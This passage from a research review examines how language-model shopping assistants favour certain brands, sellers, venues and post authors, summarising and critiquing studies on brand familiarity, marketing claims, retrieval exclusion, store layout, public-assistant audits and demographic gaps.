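In an early test, *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) gave four models fill-in-the-blank sentences about shoes, clothing, drinks and electronics. In one version, the sentence named a brand, such as "Nike (a global brand)" or "Jmofs (a local brand in Nigeria)", and the model chose a good, bad or neutral adjective for it. In the reverse version, the sentence contained the adjective, and the model chose between a global brand, a local brand and an unnamed "glocal" brand (a global brand that adapts to local taste). The brand names came from 15 countries.

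They summarised the answers with Kendall's tau, the statistic Bito and colleagues used to compare rankings. Here a positive value means global brands tend to be paired with good adjectives and local brands with bad ones, and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Brand given, adjective chosen | Adjective given, brand chosen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.185 | 0.423 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.065 | 0.294 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.082 | 0.037 |
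| Mistral-7B | 0.055 | 0.490 |

All eight correlations are positive and statistically significant, but most of those in the first column are weak. With thousands of test sentences, even a very weak correlation reaches significance. The correlations also varied widely by product. When GPT-4o chose a brand to fit an adjective, the correlation was 0.68 for electronics and 0.05 for drinks, which was not statistically significant.

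A model may know very little about Jmofs. To check this, Kamruzzaman and colleagues replaced the brand names with only the phrases "global brand" and "local brand". Seven of the eight correlations were higher than with names, so a shortage of text about local brands cannot be the whole explanation. But the result also suggests that the models were reacting largely to the words "global" and "local", which appeared beside the names in the other version too. A shop's product list rarely includes such labels. The test also gave no information about quality, so it can't show whether any of the associations were deserved.

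Two further experiments asked for recommendations. In the first, a shopper wanted gifts for two friends, one living in one of the 30 richest countries by GDP per person and the other in one of the 30 poorest. The model could suggest a luxury or a non-luxury brand for each friend, including the same type for both. GPT-4o suggested luxury brands for 98.9% of the friends in rich countries and 2.0% of those in poor ones. The other three models did so for 88% to 100% of friends in rich countries and 3% to 16% of those in poor ones. Because the purchases were gifts, the friends' budgets don't explain the gap. However, presenting a rich country and a poor one together, with two types of brand to choose from, made a contrast more likely. Separate requests might have produced a smaller gap.

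In the second test, the buyer stated a home country and asked whether to buy a global or a local brand at the same price. This time most of the models preferred local brands. GPT-4o chose them in 75% of cases, Mistral in 76% and Llama in 85%, compared with 23% for Gemma. GPT-4o's choices varied sharply by product. It chose the local brand about 99% of the time for shoes, clothing and drinks, but the global brand 98% of the time for electronics. The electronics result could reflect real information, because many countries have no strong electronics maker of their own. Kamruzzaman and colleagues compare the preference for local brands to the country-of-origin effect, in which a product's origin influences human shoppers' loyalties.

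### One real brand against nine invented ones

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in a setting closer to an actual purchase. They chose skincare because buyers can't easily judge it in advance and so rely on reputation. Each list contained one real product, such as a CeraVe moisturiser, a Paula's Choice exfoliant or an EltaMD sunscreen, and nine products with invented names. GPT-4o-mini generated the names, and Chu and Hou discarded any that returned more than 100 Google results or that the models seemed to recognise.

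Every skincare request came from the same fictional shopper, a 25-year-old male programmer with oily, acne-prone skin. He lived in California in the English prompts and in Shanghai in the Chinese ones. Using one shopper keeps differences between customers from affecting the comparison between brands, but it also limits the results to one kind of customer. In the ranking task, the model put all ten products in order. In the single-choice task, it picked one and gave a brief reason. Some experiments used a simpler choice between two products.

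In the first experiment, all ten products had the same ingredients, price, rating (4.5 stars) and number of reviews (5,000). A model with no preference would pick the real brand 10% of the time. The three models picked it in all 670 valid trials, in both languages. The result was the same for Anker charging cables and Duracell batteries, whose quality is easier to compare.

Chu and Hou then separated the effect of the brand from that of the product's listed quality. They paired a real product with an invented one and gave each either good or bad specifications. The table shows how often the models chose the real brand.

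| | Invented product has good specifications | Invented product has bad specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Real product has good specifications | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Real product has bad specifications | 3.0% | 96.7% |

The name decided nearly everything when the listings matched, and almost nothing when the invented product was clearly better on paper.

### How much better a newcomer has to be

Chu and Hou then tested how large an advantage an unknown brand needs. They improved one feature of the invented product at a time and again offered it alongside the real one. With identical listings, the invented product won 4% to 6% of the time. With the smallest improvements they tried, it won 64% of the time with a rating 0.1 stars higher, 67% with a 10% discount and 80% with twice as many reviews. They estimate that it would win half the time with an extra 0.075 stars, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times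 the reviews. These estimates assume a straight line between the results for no advantage and the smallest improvement, so the true thresholds could be lower or somewhat higher.

The averages also hide a large difference between models. When the invented brand was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o-mini switched to it in 92% of trials and Gemini in 83%, but Claude in only 22%. Claude's rate never exceeded about 42%, even with larger rating advantages. Chu and Hou call the overall pattern a "conditional monopoly", meaning dominance that lasts only until the products visibly differ. In the rating tests, the term fits only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini.

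They also varied brand, specifications and list position together in 14,395 trials. Specifications explained 82.4% of the variation in rank, position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. Brand's small share depends on how far apart the researchers set the good and bad specifications. Any product with the best specifications came first and any product with the worst came near the bottom, regardless of brand. With middling specifications, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 and the invented ones 5.6. In a shop, the retriever has already discarded most poor matches, so the candidates passed to the model may often resemble that middle group.

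### Knowledge of the brand or distrust of unknown names

A careful person might also choose CeraVe from ten identical listings, because a known name comes with a track record. Chu and Hou describe the brand as a tiebreaker and accept that its effect includes everything the model learned about the company in pre-training, such as endorsements and customers' opinions. Their experiment cannot separate that knowledge from familiarity with the name. They checked the explanations in the 21 cases where a model chose the real brand despite worse specifications, and none mentioned a product feature that was missing from the prompt. They note that this doesn't rule out hidden associations.

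The models may instead have been avoiding names they had never seen. Chu and Hou reject this explanation because small advantages were enough to overcome the preference for real brands, and because that preference was stronger for some brands than for others. With an extra 0.1 stars, the invented batteries beat Duracell 67% of the time, while the invented cables beat Anker only 43% of the time. This is good evidence against a strong penalty on unknown names, but small advantages would also overcome a mild one.

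One of Chu and Hou's preliminary checks hints at such a penalty. When they asked in Chinese for the five best sunscreens, the models named EltaMD in at most 20% of answers. Yet in the Chinese trials, EltaMD beat the nine invented brands every time. The experiments never included a real but little-known brand, the case that matters to small sellers. Such a brand has at least some reviews and mentions, so the result for invented names probably exaggerates its disadvantage.

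### Borrowed authority

Chu and Hou tested whether advertising could also break the tie by adding marketing copy to the invented product's description while keeping the specifications identical. Its win rate rose from about 4% to 73% when the copy claimed that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a clinical trial of 120 people had confirmed its effect. Claims that it was popular with other users raised the rate to 51%. Warnings of limited stock, comparisons with pricier products and appeals to the fear of losing out had little effect, with win rates between 10% and 13%.

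Chu and Hou estimate that citing a made-up clinical trial in product copy was worth as much as 0.17 stars or a 15% discount. Exaggeration worked on some models and backfired on others. When the copy added a Stanford partnership and an award, the win rate rose from 69% to 93% with GPT-4o-mini but fell from 55% to 9% with Claude.

The advantage shrank once rivals copied it. In lists of ten, the real brand's share of recommendations changed as follows when more of the nine invented brands made the same kind of claim:

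| Invented brands making the claim | Real brand's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 19.8% |
| 3 | 55.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% |
| 9 | 93.8% |

When every brand cites a clinical trial, the citation no longer distinguishes any of them, and the models go back to recommending the well-known brand. Chu and Hou liken this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each brand does better by making the claim, although the group gains little once all of them do. They also stress that invented brands without the claim received no recommendations in 1,414 trials, and call this the penalty for opting out. But those brands also received none when no brand made the claim, so the first invented brand to make it took its recommendations from the real brand.

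In all these tests the prompt contained the full product list. Chu and Hou also tested a simple retriever that gave the model only the five products whose text best matched the request. When the descriptions contained no special claims, the retriever never selected the real brand, whose share fell from 100% to zero. Invented names such as "LuxeSilk Moisture" may resemble a request for moisturiser more closely than "CeraVe" does. The trial covered only two product types and one basic retriever, but the cause resembles that of the Steam result in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, where text matching also boosted obscure titles.

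### Brands that never reach the answer

When models searched the live web, the retrieval step put little-known brands at a strong disadvantage. For *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Will Jack and three co-authors collected about 37,000 answers to 215 requests, such as one for the best payroll software for a small British firm. All four work at Unusual, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, and the paper includes marketing advice for brands. Most answers came from GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each run at low and high reasoning effort. The requests covered 19 sectors, including consumer products, but many concerned business software and services, so the results may not apply to household goods such as kettles.

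Jack and his co-authors sorted 533 brands into five levels of prominence using outside lists. The top two levels came from G2, a software review site, and the research firm Gartner. Mid-market brands came from the company database Crunchbase, specialists from recent intakes of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and regional players mainly from national company registers. The levels are a rough guide to how well known a brand is in its sector and do not measure its sales or quality.

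A brand "surfaced" if it appeared anywhere in the model's searches, the results or the answer. It counted as recommended only if two other language models both classified the answer as endorsing it. An answer can therefore mention a brand, for example as an inferior alternative, without recommending it.

| Level | Examples | Surfaced in a relevant request | Ever surfaced | Recommended once surfaced |
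|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | Salesforce, HubSpot | 77% | 100% | 25–41% |
| Established challengers | Pipedrive, Trello | 60% | 100% | 37–52% |
| Mid-market | Copper, Sentry | 23% | 88% | 34–40% |
| Specialists | Logz.io, Wrike | 8% | 52% | 25–36% |
| Regional players | Pennylane, BrightPay | 3% | 48% | 13–26% |

The first column of percentages is for Claude at high effort, and the last gives the range across the four main configurations. For Claude at high effort, multiplying the percentages for the two steps gives a category leader roughly a 31% chance of being recommended, compared with roughly 2% for a specialist and 0.4% for a regional player.

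Most of the specialists' disadvantage arises before the model compares any products. Once specialists surfaced, the models recommended them about as often as category leaders in some configurations. But 48% of specialists and 52% of regional players did not surface in any run. Of the specialists that did surface, 60% appeared only when the researchers replaced the model's own search with one of two outside tools, Exa or Brave, compared with 14% of category leaders.

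Longer conversations did not help little-known brands. In 750 four-turn dialogues between GPT-5.4-mini and another model playing a buyer, the buyer's later questions were mostly about brands from the first answer. Using a newer model helped only slightly. GPT-5.5 mentioned an average of 16.4 brands per answer, compared with 7.7 for GPT-5.4-mini, but individual specialist and regional brands were still missing from 96% to 99% of the runs in which they could have appeared.

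The figures establish that small brands seldom reach the stage of being compared on merit, but not that the missing brands deserved a place. Jack and his co-authors did not measure product quality, and they counted any brand in the right sector as relevant to a request. A French accounting program would count as missing from an answer to a British buyer. The Y Combinator intakes dated from 2023 to 2025, so some specialists were very young companies with few customers and little independent coverage. The researchers attribute the absence of these brands to poor discoverability, though they concede that a model may have ruled some out before it searched.

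### When the buyer changes, so do the brands

In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, the same team (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a buyer's self-description affects brand recommendations. They put one of ten short self-descriptions before each request, such as that of a founder without outside funding, a purchasing executive at a large American company or a bargain hunter in Britain. They collected 2,000 answers from GPT-5.4-mini at two effort settings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort, but gave Claude only four of the eight requests.

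Repeated requests for the same buyer produced sets of brands with an overlap of 0.42 to 0.51, where 1 means identical sets, so the answers varied a good deal by chance. Changing the buyer reduced the overlap to between 0.22 and 0.35, a statistically significant drop in all three configurations.

Jack and colleagues then split the brands by level. When the buyer changed, 20% to 29% of the category leaders in the combined sets differed. For mid-market brands, the figure was 67% to 75% with GPT-5.4-mini and 39% with Claude. For regional players, it was 27% to 33% with GPT-5.4-mini, and there were too few specialists to measure. Jack and colleagues' explanation for the mid-market peak is that models recommend leaders to everyone and obscure brands to hardly anyone, so the buyer's circumstances can change the choice only among brands in the middle.

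The explanation is plausible, but the peak is uncertain. The figures for each level include the changes that occur when the same buyer asks again, because the samples were too small to estimate those changes and subtract them. Mid-market brands appear in fewer than a quarter of relevant requests, so their places in the answers probably vary a lot by chance. Claude had the largest overall shift but the lowest figure for mid-market brands. If substitution among mid-market brands drove the overall effect, one would expect that figure to be high.

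Some of the changes were clearly useful. Recommendations for a British buyer included BrightPay, a payroll program, and those for a German buyer included lexoffice, an accounting program. Jack and colleagues point out that a model that recommended the same software to a lone founder and a corporate executive would arguably be failing both. They had no independent standard for which brands suited which buyer, so they could not say how much of the shift was good advice rather than stereotype.

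### Position, badges, price and ratings in a mock store

Two sellers with equally well-known brands can still get very different exposure from an AI shopper because of how the shop displays them, as Allouah and colleagues showed in a mock store of real Amazon products. Two of the five authors, including Allouah, work at the company MyCustomAI.

In the study's statistical model, each feature multiplies the odds of a purchase by a fixed factor. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge has a coefficient of 1.060, so it multiplies the odds by e^1.060, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 2.9 gives 0.32, which is a 24% chance. The table applies the same calculation to the other features, starting from 10% each time.

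| Change to the product's listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Price 10% lower | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

A 10% price cut had a smaller effect than any of the four changes above it. A seller who pays for a place in the top row would still gain with Claude and GPT-4.1 despite the "Sponsored" label, but with Gemini the label would nearly cancel the benefit of the position.

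The researchers assigned the badges at random, so a badge was unrelated to quality in this store, but the agents had no way to tell. On a real site an endorsement usually carries some information, and Allouah and colleagues note that human shoppers respond to badges too. The concern for sellers is how strongly the agents respond. With Gemini, a seller with the badge could charge 138% more without losing sales. The effect was larger when the agents received the catalogue as plain data, with no web page or pictures. In that format, the badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 56% and 73%, depending on the model. Shops that supply their catalogues to assistants this way may therefore gain even more influence over which sellers' products are chosen.

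Shoppers can reduce some of that influence through their prompts. When the prompt told the agents to ignore position and said that the user was price-sensitive, the badge had no significant effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 on the web page, and only a small one on Gemini. The agents' sensitivity to price rose at least threefold, but position still affected their choices.

Allouah and colleagues chose not to say which product an agent should buy, and they had no human shoppers for comparison, so Claude's strong preference for one Fitbit could reflect the watch's merits. Some of the changes in market share are harder to attribute to quality, because the products stayed the same. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of another watch, the Fitbit Versa, fell by 25 percentage points in its category, and a different office lamp became the bestseller.

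A seller's choice of words also shifted sales. Allouah and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite one product's title in each category, using only the product's real features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the shopping agent, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most of the individual changes in share were not statistically significant, but one desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its new title added "large" and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" towards the front. The new title may have given the agent clearer information, but a rival with an equally good pad and a clumsier title would have lost sales.

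In a later poster, Allouah and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview also favoured endorsed products and penalised sponsored ones, and that the models still favoured different positions on the page. A shop therefore cannot give products equal exposure to all AI shoppers with one fixed layout.

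## Which sellers the public AI assistants name

Researchers who give a model their own product list can explain its choice, but they can't tell which sellers shoppers see in ChatGPT or Google. Shoppers there type a short question, and the company's software determines what to search for, which pages to use and how to present the answer. Many audits bypass that software by sending requests through an API, the interface AI companies offer to programmers.

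### Shopping questions put to ChatGPT and Google

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, recorded what the public pages display. From two collections of real chatbot conversations, they selected 117 broad questions about physical consumer goods, leaving out any with a price limit, a place, a named product or more than one special requirement. The median question had eight words. In September 2026, they put each question three times to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google Search, which sometimes shows a generated answer called an AI Overview on its results page. They sent all the requests from Dutch internet addresses, without logging in.

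People in the two collections were more interested in technology than the general public, and technology magazines were among the most often displayed sources, so the results probably lean towards electronics. Of 836 answers, 700 recommended at least one product or brand. The data are sparsest for AI Overviews, because the researchers could recover one for only 134 of 351 searches.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
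|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a first-person pick | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Answers calling a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Overlap of products between repeats | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Overlap of displayed websites between repeats | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Share of displays going to the ten commonest websites | 19% | 18% | 24% |

Two lists of five products with an overlap of 0.18 share one or two products. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the comparison treated "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed from each other about as much as a ChatGPT answer differed from an AI Overview. ChatGPT was also the most likely to present its choice as a personal pick, so a shopper may get firm advice that would be different if they asked again later.

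Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not measure how often each brand appeared, so their audit cannot show whether a few brands dominate. Unstable lists don't show this either, because ChatGPT could be naming many sellers occasionally or rotating among the same few famous phones.

The audit found a low concentration of sources. In ChatGPT, 90 websites accounted for half of all displays, and in Gemini, 78 did. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average 5.4% of their displayed websites, and in 77% of comparisons they shared none. ChatGPT most often displayed the magazines TechRadar and Tom's Guide, while Gemini most often displayed PCMag. AI Overviews relied more on Reddit and YouTube, each of which appeared in about a third of the overviews with sources.

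A maker that technology magazines ignore but Reddit users like might therefore do better in AI Overviews than in ChatGPT. The audit can't confirm this, because a displayed source did not necessarily influence the recommendation. OpenAI's API reports every page a search returned, and its searches returned an average of 37 pages per answer, about three of which were cited.

### Why API results may not match the public product

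Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also sent each ChatGPT and Gemini question to the same company's API, less than a third of a second after capturing the public answer. ChatGPT's public page and its API shared only 12% of displayed websites. Random variation can't explain such a low figure, because two repeats of the same question shared 26% on the public page and 38% through the API. For Gemini, the public page and the API shared 15%, while repeats shared 30% on the public page and 43% through the API.

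The APIs and public pages also displayed different kinds of sources. ChatGPT's API displayed more manufacturers' sites and fewer magazines than its public page. The share of answers displaying YouTube was 44 percentage points higher in Gemini's API than on its public page, and the share displaying Reddit was 29 points higher.

The cause is uncertain because the companies document little of what happens between the question and the answer. The public page may use a different model or different settings than the API, and its search tool may select pages differently. The researchers tried to match the models, but ChatGPT does not show logged-out users which model they are using. When asked, it named the model the researchers were using through the API, but they could not verify this. Location may also contribute, because the researchers could give an approximate location to OpenAI's API but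 not to Gemini's.

They published this comparison for sources only, so an API audit could be wrong about the websites and still roughly right about the brands, but that isn't a safe assumption. The same caution applies to *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, whose 37,000 runs all went through APIs.

### A full list of the venues in two tourist areas

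An audit that only collects answers can't count the sellers that assistants leave out, because that requires a list of every seller they could have named. Will Jack and his co-authors had a list of 533 selected brands, so their finding that about half of the specialist and regional brands never appeared applies to that selection, not to a whole market.

*Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) instead uses a census of a market, made up of venues rather than products. It covers 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in Canggu and Ubud, two areas of Bali, Indonesia. Google's database of places returns at most 20 results per search, so Pitenin split the map into smaller and smaller cells wherever a search reached that limit. A check on names that the assistants had recommended added another 70 venues.

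The questions represented eight invented types of customer, including a remote worker, a couple on a date, a backpacker and a family with children. Each type had six wordings for each of two areas, which made 96 questions. Over seven days, Pitenin put them repeatedly to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity through their APIs, with web search switched on, and collected 2,208 answers.

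The answers contained 9,791 recommendations, about four per answer, but named only 689 venues. The other 4,087 venues, 85.6% of the market, received none. Even among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, 72.6% received none. If each recommendation had gone to a random venue, only about 13% would have received none. This comparison shows how selective the assistants were, but it doesn't measure fairness, because random picks would be poor advice.

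Without the census, the same answers would suggest a fairly open market. The most recommended venue, Seniman Coffee in Ubud, got 1.9% of the recommendations, and the top 25 together got 28.5%. The Gini index among the 689 recommended venues was 0.67. Including the venues with no recommendations raises it sharply:

Gini index for all venues = 0.856 + 0.144 × 0.67 = 0.95

Here 0.856 is the share of venues with no recommendations and 0.144 is the share with at least one.

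The Bali answers were also unstable. When the same model answered the same question again, the overlap between the two sets of venues averaged 0.45 for Gemini, 0.40 for Perplexity, 0.29 for OpenAI's model and 0.22 for Claude, which Pitenin had limited to two searches per answer. Despite this variation, the four systems together named only one venue in seven. A seller missing from one answer may have been left out by chance, but repeating the question does not eventually bring in every seller.

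Pitenin calls 85.6% a minimum, because the census omits many stalls, hotel counters and other small outlets that assistants rarely name. A comparison with the place database Foursquare suggests that a broader list might have about 9,400 entries, in which case at least 92.6% received no recommendation. More varied questions would lower the figure. None of the 96 questions asked for pizza or Japanese food, so restaurants serving them had few chances to be named. All the questions were in English, which may have favoured places that tourists write about.

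### Which venues the assistants named

Pitenin then compared the venues named in the answers with a sample of those that were not. The table gives the factor by which each feature multiplies a venue's odds of being named. For features marked "per SD", the factor applies to an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much venues typically differ.

| Feature of the venue | Odds of a recommendation | Odds of first place, once recommended |
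|---|---|---|
| Has its own website | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| Number of Google reviews (per SD) | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Price information listed | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| Mentions on the web (per SD) | 1.44 | 0.92 (not significant) |
| Number of review sites and blogs covering it (per SD) | 0.90 (not significant) | 1.23 |
| Star rating (per SD) | 0.89 (not significant) | 1.17 |

A typical venue in this comparison appeared in about 0.65% of the answers for its area. At such low rates, odds and probability are almost the same, so a venue with a website was nearly twice as likely to be recommended as one without. A higher star rating made no detectable difference to whether a venue was recommended, but among recommended venues, those with higher ratings were more likely to be listed first.

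Pitenin attributes this to the order in which the systems work. The model can compare ratings only after the search has found pages that mention a venue, and a place with few reviews and no website leaves little to find. The same requirement kept most specialist brands out of the answers Jack and his co-authors collected. Reliance on search may also explain why the assistants recommended permanently closed venues 93 times but apparently invented only one name, since old reviews and articles stay online after a place shuts.

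Several things weaken the result on ratings. Pitenin calls the rating the strongest signal for the order within an answer, but the number of reviews has a larger factor in the table. The comparison sample was also stratified by rating and number of reviews, which can distort the estimates for those two features unless the sample kept the proportions of the whole market. Finally, the figures are associations. Because well-run businesses tend to have both a website and a good reputation, the effect of building a website may be smaller than the estimated 1.92.

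Errors in matching the names in the answers to the census also affected the results. A Foursquare listing at first appeared to raise a venue's odds of being named by 70%, but the advantage disappeared after Pitenin corrected the errors.

Norly, which sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, funded and conducted the study. Pitenin published the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data collection, and reported the null result for Foursquare even though the study was partly designed to find an effect there. The main positive findings are still convenient for Norly, because a café owner who believes that reviews and web presence determine which cafés AI assistants name is a likely customer.

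The general pattern is more likely to carry over to products than the percentages are. Kettles don't compete only with others in the same neighbourhood, so it would be much harder to list every kettle an assistant could have named. Merchants also send catalogues directly to OpenAI, which may bring in products that have little coverage on the web.

### Best sellers and established brands

In Bali, the number of reviews and the number of web mentions each predicted a recommendation when the other was held constant. The number of reviews roughly tracks how many customers a business has had, while the number of web mentions is closer to a measure of how well known it is. Zac and Gal (2025) argue in *The price of advice* that these two kinds of popularity diverge in shopping. Shops such as Amazon tend to put best sellers first, while Zac and Gal think assistants shift attention to established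 brands, which often cost more because people recognise the name.

Most measures of popularity bias count only purchases or ratings within one dataset, not how well known a brand is. Suppose an unknown maker sells 10,000 packs of black T-shirts a month on Amazon and a famous sportswear brand sells 500 of a similar shirt. If ratings followed sales, an assistant that recommended the famous brand's shirt instead of the unknown maker's would lower its log popularity difference by ln(20), or 3.0. It would appear less biased towards popular goods even though it had replaced an unknown seller with a famous one.

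In a laboratory experiment, Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they did not spend. One group used ordinary search, and the others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items within the budget. People who used an assistant spent more, but the Amazon ratings of what they bought were no better. In simulations run through APIs, a small number of established brands took most of the top places.

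The spending results support the argument only indirectly. The largest increase, averaging more than one euro, came with the assistant instructed to upsell, so it is better evidence of what a shop could make an assistant do than of how ordinary assistants treat brands. Participants with an assistant also found the task harder, and tired shoppers may settle for a familiar name. Amazon ratings are a crude measure of quality, and a shirt from a better-known brand might last longer.

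The shift is plausible for an assistant like ChatGPT, which has text about brands but no sales records of its own, and less so for a shop's own assistant, which can use both. Renown may also matter less when the assistant has detailed product data, since in Chu and Hou's tests brand names mostly mattered when listings otherwise matched. A direct test would give the same products to a sales ranking and to an assistant, and record each product's sales and renown separately.

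### A vendor's count of online stores

Recomaze's *State of AI Commerce 2026* (2026) seems to contradict the claim that established brands dominate. Recomaze took 9,720 online stores from BuiltWith, a database of websites, and in April 2026 asked Gemini six shopping questions about each store's product category, without naming the store. According to The Next Web's *AI is choosing which online stores you see*, Recomaze sells tools that track a store's visibility in AI answers and rewrite its catalogue to increase that visibility, so the company benefits when merchants worry about being overlooked.

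Gemini recommended the tested store in 14% of cases, and 60% of the stores did not come up for any of their six questions. Part of that 60% is due to chance, because about 40% of stores would not have come up even if every store had the same 14% chance each time. The difference suggests that some stores have systematically worse chances, but six questions per store, each asked once, are too few to identify which ones.

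The answers named 50,287 different brands. Etsy had the largest share at 1.3%, and the top hundred together had 11%. The study's design nearly guarantees low shares, so they are weak evidence for Recomaze's conclusion that AI does not recommend the giants. Almost every test used a different question, about products as unrelated as drum lessons and cocktail capsules. If each of a thousand product types had a different seller that won every time, each seller would still have only 0.1% of the total. The brand shares also cover only the tests that the examined store lost. Even so, the top five were Etsy, Walmart, Target, Nordstrom and eBay.

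The count is more useful for comparing types of goods. In home and living, 74% of stores received no recommendation, compared with 67% in clothing and 52% in food and drink. Recomaze suggests that text-based systems struggle with products people choose by their looks. But it could not categorize about 42% of the data, so these differences are provisional.

### What an empty account hides

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues opened a fresh browser profile for every ChatGPT and Gemini request, and the API tests used no customer account. This keeps one answer from influencing the next, but it also leaves the model without a shopper's history. Pitenin's invented backpackers and couples described themselves in a sentence or two, which gives a model much less information than years of purchases, saved memories and past conversations.

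So none of these audits can show how Ruth's forty purchases would change her list of kettles. Her history might lead the assistant to name a small brand she had bought before, or to name more of the bestsellers that shops had already shown her. It might also make the answers vary less from one request to the next.

Testing an assistant from an account with no history can miss differences between shoppers even when it gets the average right. Suppose a small toolmaker appears in 60% of the answers men receive and 20% of the answers women receive. Auditors using accounts without histories might find the maker in 40% of answers and miss the gap between men and women.

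The public audits did not test retailers' own assistants, which can draw on the store's purchase records. EMARKETER's *Shoppers still buy through retailers' own AI, not ChatGPT* forecasts that these assistants will account for 54.1% of the online retail sales that AI generates in the United States in 2026.

Auditors could give test accounts realistic histories or ask real shoppers to share the answers they receive. Regulation may also help in Europe. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits and access to data for researchers.

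## Demographic groups among providers: a test with authors of known identity

Data on the people behind products is scarce, so the most detailed evidence on whether some demographic groups of providers get less exposure comes from social media posts. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose among Twitter/X posts by people who had reported their age, race, income and other characteristics in a survey. Researchers usually have to guess such characteristics from posts or profiles, which makes the test circular if the same wording influences both the guess and the recommendation.

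### Ten posts from every hundred

The pool contained 10,000 posts by 1,000 members of a YouGov survey panel. Pagan and colleagues sorted the posts by date, divided them into 100 sets of 100 and had a model pick the top ten from each set. They used GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, and gave each model six versions of the prompt. In one they asked only for a ranking, and in the other five they asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, attract engagement, inform readers or provoke debate.

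They also varied the information the model received: the post's text alone, the text with data on the author's account (such as the follower count), the text with the post's likes and retweets, the text with both, or all of that plus the author's answers about nine characteristics. Comparing these conditions separates three causes of unequal exposure. The model can favor content that one group writes more often, rely on engagement counts that are higher for one group, or respond to the author's stated identity.

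For each group, Pagan and colleagues subtracted its share of the rejected posts from its share of the chosen ones. The table shows the average gap (the median for Black authors) when the models saw only the text. The last column converts the gap into each group's estimated share of the chosen posts, assuming that every author contributed ten posts.

| Authors | Share of panel | Gap, percentage points | Estimated share of chosen posts |
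|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | 18.0% | +3.5 | 21.2% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 15.7% | −2.7 | 13.3% |
| Black | 8.6% | −2.1 | 6.7% |
| Politically left | 20.4% | +3.8 | 23.8% |
| Politically centrist | 31.3% | −4.9 | 26.9% |
| Politically right | 10.4% | +2.6 | 12.7% |

Black authors lost the largest share of places of any group in the table, about 22% of what equal treatment would have given them. All three models chose their posts too rarely, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. But the panel included only 86 Black authors and was older and more centrist than Twitter/X users in general, so the gap on a real platform could be much larger or smaller.

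These gaps measure departures from equal shares. Pagan and colleagues did not measure how much readers would have valued each post, so the gaps don't show that the models passed over better ones.

### Preference for certain content

All three models preferred longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, and especially posts about news and social issues. When Pagan and colleagues simply asked for a ranking, the share of news posts was 27.6 percentage points higher among chosen posts than among rejected ones. News accounted for 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 and over and 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24, a group of only 16 people.

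The preference for news alone could produce most of the older authors' advantage. News made up 34.7% of the pool, so a gap of 27.6 points implies that the models chose about 17% of news posts and 6% of the others. A model that selected by topic alone would then choose about 11.5% of the posts by authors aged 65 and over, against 10% of all posts. This gives a gap of roughly three points, close to the measured 3.5.

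Pagan and colleagues tested how much of the gaps overall the posts' content explained, using a regression that compares chosen and rejected posts within each set of 100. Across the three models, 78 associations between a demographic category and the model's choices were statistically significant. When the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, the median coefficient fell by 32.8%, 25 of the 78 lost significance and three changed direction. The age gaps in the table remained significant for all three models, but the gap for Black authors remained significant only for Claude.

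The coefficients would have fallen to about zero if the measured features explained everything. The remainder may come from aspects of the text that the analysis missed. For example, it used only 18 topics, so a post about local taxes and one about police violence could get the same topic label. The models may also have responded to hints of the author's identity. The count of 78 is probably too high because the regression treats each set under each objective as separate evidence, even though the posts are the same.

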